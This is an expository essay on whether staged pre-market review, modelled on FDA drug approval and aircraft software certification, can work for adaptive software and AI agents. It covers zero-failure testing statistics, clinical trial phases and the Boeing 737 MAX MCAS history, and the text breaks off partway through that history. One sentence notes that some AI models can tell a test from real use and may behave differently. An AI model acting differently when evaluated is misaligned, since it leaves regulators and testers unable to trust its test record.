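# Staged pre-market review for adaptive software and autonomous agents

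## What review before sale assumes about a product

Pre-market review is an assessment that a maker must complete before anyone may sell or use its product. Medicines and airliners both go through it in stages. A drug company tries a new compound on animals, then on small groups of people, then on larger ones. An aircraft maker gathers evidence over years of analysis, ground tests and flights. In each case, a public authority then decides whether to approve the product. This method assumes that the product on sale next year will behave as it did in the tests.

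Software does not fit that idea well. Some programs keep learning after release, and others stay fixed but act through tools, accounts and data that their users choose. At a US congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nonetheless called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) thought the debate that followed relied largely on vague metaphors, and set out what such a regime consists of.

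### Approval and its neighbours

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as putting the product on sale. Both the power to require tests and the power to decide matter. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results to the government, but no permission depended on those results. The EU AI Act requires an assessment before high-risk systems reach the market, but it often lets the maker carry out that assessment itself. When one regulator holds both powers, each strengthens the other, because a firm that needs approval will run its trials the way the regulator wants. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from the trials and very little from the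 decision.

The FDA uses several kinds of control. Its consumer guide *Is It Really "FDA Approved"?* describes premarket approval as an expert review of safety, quality and effectiveness, followed by the agency's permission to sell. New drugs need this approval. The manufacturer does the laboratory, animal and human tests, and FDA staff evaluate them. Infant formula is reviewed but not approved. The manufacturer must submit its information at least 90 days before marketing a new formula, and the FDA examines it and can object. Approval regulation is therefore the strictest form of pre-market review.

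Registration requires less than pre-market review. As Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a firm that registers gives the government information about itself or its activities, often pays a fee, and keeps the entry up to date. The official who receives the form does not normally judge whether the product works. Some sellers of medical devices still advertise themselves as "FDA registered", but the FDA warns buyers that an entry in its device database does not denote approval. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registers of this kind for autonomous agents and for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Guha and colleagues note that some regimes called registration work more like licensing, and most proposals for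 AI registers would ban the use of an unregistered model.

American cars come to market through self-certification, without type approval, in which a government approves a vehicle model before sale. According to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets federal standards and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. The government's main powers apply later. It can impose a penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation, and a manufacturer whose product has a safety defect must notify the owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge.

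Dietary supplements are the furthest from the approval model. Many go on sale without any notice to the FDA, which inspects factories, monitors reports of adverse events and intervenes when a safety concern arises. The advantage of this post-market enforcement is that its evidence comes from real use, so nobody has to infer from tests how a product will perform outside them. But users can be harmed before the FDA acts. Approval prevents some of that harm, but only if the inference from tests to real use is sound.

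### Three ways behaviour can depend on run time

The argument is simplest for a product that stays the same. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process. It learns, for example from new cases, and an update then puts into use the new version, which may read the same scan differently. The agency conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for" such products. When it issued final guidance on the matter in December 2024, the AI devices on the American market were still locked, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

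The FDA's definition does not fit language models well. They usually choose each word partly at random, so an unaltered model can give two different answers to the same question. It is more useful to define the terms by whether the software changes than by whether its answers do. Locked software keeps the same code and learned parameters (the numbers set during training) until the maker releases a new version. Adaptive software changes its own behaviour after release by learning from data or experience.

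Either sort of system works inside a run-time environment, which is everything that can alter its behaviour in use, including inputs, users, tools, permissions, stored memory and other systems. The environment matters most for agents, AI systems that plan and take a series of actions through external tools with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls on outside software, carries out the intermediate steps without asking each time, and revises its plan based on the results. An agent also changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or completing a payment.

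Behaviour can come to depend on run time in three ways, and even locked software is open to all of them.

*The software learns.* The simplest case is an adaptive algorithm that tunes itself to one hospital's patients or one physician's preferences. But a locked model can also pick up a pattern from the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning, and an agent built on it can store notes from earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues count both as "adaptiveness after deployment" in the sense of the EU AI Act. An agent that keeps notes on its customers may treat the hundredth differently from the first, even though the model's parameters have not changed. Whether that system counts as locked depends on whether the term refers to the model or the whole agent.

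*Inputs and surroundings change.* The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, and lost money on it. A second round there, with improved models and closer oversight, went substantially better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts the episode and emphasizes how easily users could manipulate the agent. The evidence is anecdotal, with a single trial in each place and no controls, but a reviewer who had seen only the results from Anthropic's offices would have misjudged how the system would perform at the newspaper.

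*Someone changes the tools, permissions or memory.* Guha and colleagues describe a regulator who finds a model too weak to need registration, then discovers that a new prompting technique or a connection to other software has put it over the threshold. Neither change alters the model's parameters. A change in permissions can also make a product riskier without altering them. Suppose two agents run identical software, but one may only draft emails and the other may also send them. A mistake that would stay in the first agent's drafts folder reaches a customer when the second agent makes it.

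The difference between the last two kinds of change matters for regulation. A person or a company has to grant a permission, so a rule could require a fresh check at that point, whereas surroundings drift without anyone's decision. With agents, both kinds of change tend to happen together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists open-ended operating environments, the new openings for attack that tools create, and behaviour that emerges from multi-step planning among the reasons agents are hard to validate before release.

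### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system passes every test. The failure rate that this rules out follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would come through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

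(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure (exactly 2,995), and showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million.

Doctors know the same formula in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember that after n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 3%. Supporting the same claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fails, and roughly 4,700 if one does.

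"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass one such test in twenty. The figure is not the probability that this particular system is good enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to put a number on what she believed before the tests began.

Engineers call this method *zero-failure testing*, and the calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that every trial tests the same product. If the software changes halfway through, neither version has undergone 3,000 trials. The second is that every run has the same probability of failure, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as the usual simple approach. The third, which the paper also mentions, is that developers have already calibrated the system with the aim of passing.

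Review before sale also assumes that test results are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons to doubt this. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a driverless car to make several mistakes in a row. Rough weather can put an aircraft's control system under increasing stress. One failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so once a system's surroundings lead it into that region, it stays there for a while.

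The effect on the bound can be large. Suppose 3,000 trials come from 30 drives of 100 trials each and, as an extreme case, all the trials in a drive succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and a perfect record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 10, a bound a hundred times weaker than if all 3,000 trials were independent. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence still leads to a cautious claim in some scenarios, but that in others a spotless record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because a long run of successes is also what one would see if the trials were strongly linked and the system had not yet reached a stretch of trials in which it fails.

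### The same system in a different mix

The remaining assumption is that the trials contain the same mix of conditions as real use. Imagine a system that fails 0.1% of the time in setting A and 5% of the time in setting B. Testers draw 95% of their trials from A and 5% from B, and they find a failure rate of

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

Customers then use the system half the time in each setting:

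0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

About 77 in 3,000 uses fail, more than seven times the ten expected from the test. The system has not changed, and nobody made an error in testing.

The problem remains even if all 3,000 trials in the original mix succeed. That result would put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the overall failure rate, but only 150 of the trials were in setting B, so the upper bound there would be 1 in 50. A system that never fails in A and fails 2% of the time in B would have an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in the original mix, but 1 in 100 if use were split evenly between the two settings.

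Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while a colleague who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes modelling how often each situation occurs within the operational design domain (the declared conditions in which a system is meant to work) and sampling or weighting the tests accordingly.

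Weighting corrects for a change in proportions if testers have measured each setting separately. In the example above, the failure rates for A and B are enough to calculate the rate for any mix of the two. Weighting can't account for a setting C that the tests left out, and it requires many trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten settings takes 3,000 trials per setting, or 30,000 in total. Wiesbrock would like testers to keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is uniform within every class, but he admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. Agents require far more trials. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would total more than three million, even without varying the users, the data or the task. Testers could run far fewer trials if they first showed that most combinations behave alike.

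### Three premises

An approval carries over from test to use only if

1. the thing in use is the thing that the maker tested;
2. the test conditions represent the conditions of use; and
3. the harms that matter are known, and common enough to appear in the tests.

Adaptive software threatens the first premise, since each update produces a version that the reviewers have not seen. A regulator can ask for new tests after every change, but it then relies less and less on the original approval.

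Agents threaten both of the first two premises. A new tool or a growing memory changes the product, while new users and tasks change the conditions in which it is used. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, which may change how they behave. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the EU AI Act. They read it as tacitly assuming that a system has clear bounds when it enters use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

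Rare and severe harms threaten the third premise even for a locked product in familiar surroundings. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million uses would take some thirty million clean trials, yet a service with ten million uses a day would produce that failure about once a day. Harms that nobody has thought of are even harder to rule out, because a trial counts as a failure only if somebody has decided beforehand what failure looks like. Carpenter and Ezell, who count known and measurable risks among the conditions that make drug approval workable, recall the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. None of those tests included a severe enough fall in house prices, so repeating them more often would not have helped.

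## Drug approval and what a clinical trial can show

A drug meets the first of these premises better than almost any other product, because the tablet in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the tablet in the trial. It is harder to ensure that the trial resembles ordinary use and that every serious harm is known and common enough to show up. American regulators address both problems by letting a company give the drug to more and more people, with checks along the way and further duties after approval.

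### From animal studies to the market

A company must submit an Investigational New Drug application before it tests a drug in people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the application includes results from animal studies, manufacturing details, plans for the human trials and any earlier data from people. The agency has 30 days to review it. The agency can place a "clinical hold" on the trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or if the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments meant to improve the trial's design.

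Trials in people then go through three phases, and a fourth can follow approval.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy volunteers | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Which side effects appear in patients, and what should a larger trial measure? | About 33% |
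| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit a specific group of patients, and what longer-term harms appear? | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | What else emerges once the drug is in use? | – |

Multiplying the rates shows that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Phase 2 removes the most, about 47 of the 100, even though its trials are too small to show that a drug works. Most of the drugs that drop out therefore do so before more than a few hundred people have taken them. Researchers also use the results of each phase to plan the next. For example, they use animal data to guide the first human doses and Phase 2 results to write the Phase 3 protocol.

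The company then submits a new drug application, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as massive. Little in it should surprise the FDA, which has been watching the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. FDA staff have to decide whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as the label directs. All drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks. After approval, the FDA can order more studies, require a new warning or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies have a commercial reason to cooperate. The newest drugs earn the most, so even a profitable company depends on the FDA's view of its next application.

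### One pivotal trial or two

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". For decades the FDA usually took that to mean at least two pivotal trials, the large late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

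In February 2026 that exception became the default. BioPharma Dive reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad had announced an end to what they called the "two-trial dogma". Former senior officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. In June the FDA published the details in a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and invited comments until September 22. Under the draft, one trial can be enough, but only with supporting evidence. The FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial backed by evidence from earlier phases, or an ordinary good trial with strong confirmatory evidence from elsewhere.

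The FDA was already approving drugs on fewer trials before the default changed. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* puts the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials at 80.6% in 1995–1997 and 52.8% in 2015–2017. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 69.4% of the drugs approved in 2024 had only one supporting trial. The two papers count trials differently, so their figures can't be combined into one series, but both show a decline. The new default matters most for common diseases, because drugs for cancers and rare diseases were already approved more often on a single trial, as AJMC noted.

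The usual statistical threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. Requiring success in two independent trials reduces that chance to 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach a pivotal trial, that 100 of them work, and that the trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Then 90 working drugs pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If 500 of the 1,000 had worked, that share would be under 3%. Requiring a second trial would bring it below 1% even if only 100 worked, but would also reject nine more working drugs.

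The FDA's draft likewise warns that one trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives when scientists have little reason beforehand to expect a drug to work. Confirmatory evidence raises the prior odds that the drug works. It can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or from other drugs of the same class. The FDA also notes that two trials of different design may be more convincing than two identical ones, which can share a hidden flaw and so give correlated results. A software maker that wanted approval on one trial would also need some reason, apart from the trial's results, to expect the product to work.

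### What randomisation establishes

In a randomised trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo or standard treatment. The two groups then differ at the outset only by chance, and in a large trial those differences mostly even out. If the treated patients do better, this rules out the explanation that they were going to recover anyway. A placebo and "blinding", which keeps patients and investigators from knowing who got what, guard against wishful reporting. These protections can fail if many patients drop out, which can upset the balance between the groups, or if a recognisable side effect reveals who is taking the drug. In the FDA's example, a patient who has guessed the treatment may try harder on a walking test.

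A clinical trial estimates a drug's average effect. Let Y₁ be how a patient would fare with the drug and Y₀ how the same patient would fare without it. Nobody observes both, but because patients are assigned to groups at random, the treated group's mean estimates the mean of Y₁ for everyone enrolled, and the control group's mean estimates the mean of Y₀. The difference between them estimates the mean of Y₁ − Y₀. The two means alone cannot show whether an average gain of 10 points on a symptom scale came from every patient gaining 10, or from half gaining 30 and the other half losing 10.

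Randomisation also doesn't affect who enrols. The FDA wants participants to resemble the people who will take the drug, but it accepts scientifically justified exclusions, such as excluding people who take another medicine that would be dangerous in combination with the drug. This protects volunteers, but the trial then provides no evidence about patients who take both. To apply a result to people outside the trial, the company needs a biological argument. For example, the agency sometimes accepts adult results for children if the disease progresses similarly in both groups and they respond similarly to the drug.

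Software companies can randomly assign users to two versions of a product far more cheaply than a hospital can randomly assign patients to treatments, and on a much larger scale. But the average difference they measure still describes only the versions and users in the experiment.

### How small a harm a trial can detect

The FDA still uses the ICH guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on. It covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken such a drug before approval. Under the guideline, it is enough for 300 to 600 of them to have taken it for six months and 100 for a year.

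Under the zero-failure bound, a harm that none of the 1,500 people suffers could still have a true rate as high as 1 in 500. ICH puts the limit for delayed harms at 3%, because only 100 people are treated for a year. A Phase 3 trial with 3,000 participants, the top of the usual range, has the same limit of 1 in 500 if half of them take a placebo. If a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 5,000, no case would appear in about three-quarters of programmes with 1,500 people, but there would be about 200 cases among the first million users. ICH does not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

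That calculation assumes that doctors would recognise the harm. They might not if it is also a common illness. If a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%, the expected number of heart attacks is 15 in an untreated group of 1,500 and 22.5 in a treated group of the same size. Chance produces differences of about six cases between groups of this size, so a gap of seven or eight would not attract much notice, even though the drug would be causing a heart attack in 1 of every 200 patients. A control group makes the comparison possible, but a larger trial would be needed to establish that the drug was responsible.

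Many drugs reach the market on less evidence than this. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had tested a typical drug in 580 patients under standard review and in 104 under expedited review, according to Pharmafile's *FDA speed reviews raises drug safety concerns*. If none of those patients experienced a given harm, its true rate could still be about 1 in 190 for the drug under standard review and 1 in 35 for the drug under expedited review.

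### What comes to light afterwards

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products, or 32%, had at least one. For those products, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, which is longer than the usual Phase 3 trial.

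Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. In nearly all the other cases, doctors could keep prescribing the drug, with better information about its risks. Whether a safety event is recorded also depends partly on whether someone was looking for problems, so the 32% is not a rate of wrong approvals. Events were about twice as frequent for products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on an early indicator of benefit. They were also more frequent for products approved close to the agency's deadline, but less than half as frequent when the review had taken under 200 days. Speed alone does not explain this pattern, and the quickest reviews may have been the easiest cases.

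*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the 69% is not directly comparable with their 32%.

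The FDA approves drugs on evidence it knows is incomplete, and it asks companies for more. Of the 110 new drugs and biological products it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one mandatory follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies have often been slow to complete this follow-up work. Five years after the 2008 approvals, they had fulfilled 26 of 85 follow-up commitments and submitted 8 more for review, according to a count by Moore and Furberg cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

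The 2008 figure measured how many studies companies had finished, while recent figures, which look much better, measure how many open studies are on schedule. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reported that 70% of open mandatory studies (1,147 of 1,636) and 80% of open voluntary ones (307 of 386) were on schedule at the end of fiscal year 2024. Under the definitions in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, a study that has not started counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes. The same FDA report shows that the agency did not receive 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due that year.

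The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes the weakness to a loss of leverage. A company has the strongest reason to comply while it is waiting for permission to sell, and much less once it is selling. The FDA still has legal powers then but might not use them. Narayan and colleagues recount that companies can be fined up to $10,000 a day for publishing trial results late, yet by 2021 the agency had sent four notices of noncompliance and collected no fines. A scheme that approved adaptive software early and relied on monitoring to catch later changes would depend on the least effective part of drug regulation, unless the regulator held back some permissions.

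### The conditions that make approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell argue that for a system like this to work, the regulator needs an identifiable product and needs to know which firms are responsible. With drugs, the product is the molecule, and researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Drug developers are easy to identify because their costs are high and because they must claim a molecule in a patent to protect it.

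The harms have to be known and measurable. A drug could in theory affect the body in unlimited ways, but toxicologists know where to look first. Many drugs pass through the liver, and doctors have long had standard ways to detect and grade liver damage. Testing and development must also be visible. A company can't easily hide a trial that needs hospitals, ethics approval and a registered drug, or secretly sell a new medicine to patients whose insurers pay only for listed ones. Review also depends on the industry having few enough firms to watch, and on doctors and other professionals enforcing their own standards.

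Carpenter and Ezell stress that law created some of these conditions. The duty to register an experimental drug, for example, helps make drug trials visible. A legislature may therefore be able to supply conditions that software lacks today. Software has one advantage over drugs, which is that a digital fingerprint computed from a program's files identifies the exact version. The fingerprint does not cover the accounts, tools and stored notes that an agent uses, unless someone decides that they are part of the product. The lack of visibility is a larger problem, because a software company can run a test a thousand times on its own machines and report the best result without any hospital or insurer noticing.

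A drug's effects also depend on its conditions of use, so the contrast is not absolute. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin enough to cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a disease or age group that the FDA never considered. Patients in ordinary clinics are often older and sicker than those in the trials.

A drug's surroundings are still easier to manage than an agent's. A second medicine can make a drug stronger, weaker or more toxic, but it acts within the same body, where doctors know many of the danger signs. A new tool can give an agent a new ability, such as moving money. A doctor and a pharmacist can also check most prescriptions for known interactions, whereas a customer can often connect an agent to a new account without asking anyone. Patients start a drug on different days, so early injuries can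 serve as a warning to the rest, but a faulty software update can reach every user within hours.

### Approving a product that varies

Drug regulators sometimes approve a product they know will change. Flu vaccines are the oldest example. The World Health Organization recommends virus strains for each season, the FDA chooses the strains for the United States, and manufacturers update their licensed vaccines without a new trial of effectiveness. The production process, dose and quality tests stay the same. Regulators also have decades of evidence on how vaccines made this way behave after a strain change. Protection still varies from year to year, depending on how well the strains match the circulating viruses.

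A manufacturer that changes the method cannot rely on this arrangement. Moderna needed a separate application for its seasonal flu vaccine made with messenger RNA. The FDA at first refused to review the application, then agreed to review it in February 2026, AJMC reported.

The closest equivalent in software is retraining one model every year on new data, using a fixed procedure. A regulator could approve the procedure, limit what may change and check each version before release. But retraining can alter a model's answers even on cases that barely appear in the new data, so the maker would have to repeat the full set of tests or build up a record of past updates comparable to that for vaccines. The precedent also doesn't cover software that learns between releases, because a vaccine doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

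The newer example concerns treatments that a company designs for a handful of patients, or even for one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance that the FDA issued on February 23, 2026. It covers gene editing and RNA-based therapies for genetic diseases with a known biological cause. A randomised trial is often impossible with so few patients. Prasad and Makary had earlier set out what could take its place, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) summarises their list:

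- a well-understood disease, and a therapy aimed at its underlying cause;
- evidence that the therapy reached its target and altered it;
- information on how the disease runs without treatment; and
- an improvement in the patient's condition.

The treatment can differ from patient to patient. In a gene editor, the short RNA sequence that guides the enzyme can change while the enzyme and the particle that carries it stay the same. The causal explanation has to hold every time, and doctors can check one step of it directly by testing whether the edit took place. The drawback is limited evidence on harm. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, warns companies that they may have limited safety data at the time of approval. The FDA is willing to accept more uncertainty when a disease is severe and rare and has no good treatment.

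Some software changes would meet a similar standard. An engineer who corrects a unit conversion in a dose calculator can trace the effect from the altered line to the result on the screen. She can't trace the effect of a new round of training through a large neural network in the same way. Software buyers also have less reason to accept an uncertain product, since few of them would face a fatal disease without it.

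## Aircraft software certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on the kind of tracing an engineer can do with a dose calculator. They can't test an airliner's flight-control software in a trial with 3,000 volunteers, so they ask the manufacturer to show what each part of the program is for, how it could fail and what would follow. Flying became very safe under this method. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the worldwide average over five years was one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Specialists from two US agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities conducted the review after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

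### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the aviation authority's safety standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance, and they record difficult points in "issue papers". A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. It then has to assess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The original 737 dates from 1967. The MAX, its twelfth derivative, received an amended certificate in March 2017.

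*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the safety assessment works. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail and grade every failure by its effect. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and the design assurance level, which governs how much evidence the software's developers must produce.

| Effect of the failure | Must be rarer than | Software level | What tests must exercise in the code |
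|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set amount |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | No set amount |

The level depends on what the software does in the aircraft. Luettig and colleagues built a system that detects which lights are connected in an aircraft. It would need level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

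### What DO-178C asks for

The standard for the software is DO-178C, from the aviation standards body RTCA. It sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers begin with requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them until a programmer can write code from them. They link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. The links run in both directions, so developers can find requirements without tests and code that no requirement explains. Under configuration control, they label every version of every file so that they can rebuild the exact program they tested and see who approved each change.

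Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a function switches on if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. One test, with all three conditions true, runs every statement. Adding a second test, in which the function stays off, covers both outcomes of the decision. Level A requires at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, Level A would require at least 11 tests and testing every combination would take 1,024, which is why the compromise is appealing. But none of these tests would reveal a problem if the sensor that measures the nose angle were wrong, because the code would still do what its requirement says.

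All this evidence concerns how people developed and checked the software, not how often it fails, so meeting level A doesn't show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Why nobody measures the rate

The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system with this failure rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

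By the zero-failure bound, showing by test that a system meets the target would take some 3 billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or more than three centuries for a thousand aircraft.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) rejected two apparent shortcuts to showing that software is reliable enough. The first is to extrapolate from the bugs that developers find and fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

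The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing for joint failures would again take too long, since two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

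Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Someone with no prior information who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have the same confidence in a billion hours, she would need to have watched a billion failure-free hours or had strong reasons for confidence beforehand. A good development process might supply such reasons, but it has usually been used on only a few past projects. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail the next time.

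RTCA's committee knew about the problem, so DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the same position in an earlier edition as demanding a very low failure rate but, because nobody could prove that rate, using "some other, insufficient method of certification". Defenders of the standard have since cited Littlewood and Strigini's argument in its favour, reasoning that if the rate cannot be measured, it makes sense to certify software without measuring it.

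Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that defence. They think good practice is a sensible way to get good software but doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its practices work. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks its results are correct. A simulator also includes its developers' assumptions about the world outside the software, and some of those assumptions were wrong on the 737 MAX.

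### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in a different position, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer, to keep the handling within the rules. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots.

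Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Because controls have less effect at low speed, MCAS had to move the stabiliser further. The maximum movement in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had based its safety assessment on revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values to a lookup table, and the aircraft received its certificate with revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore needed no update.

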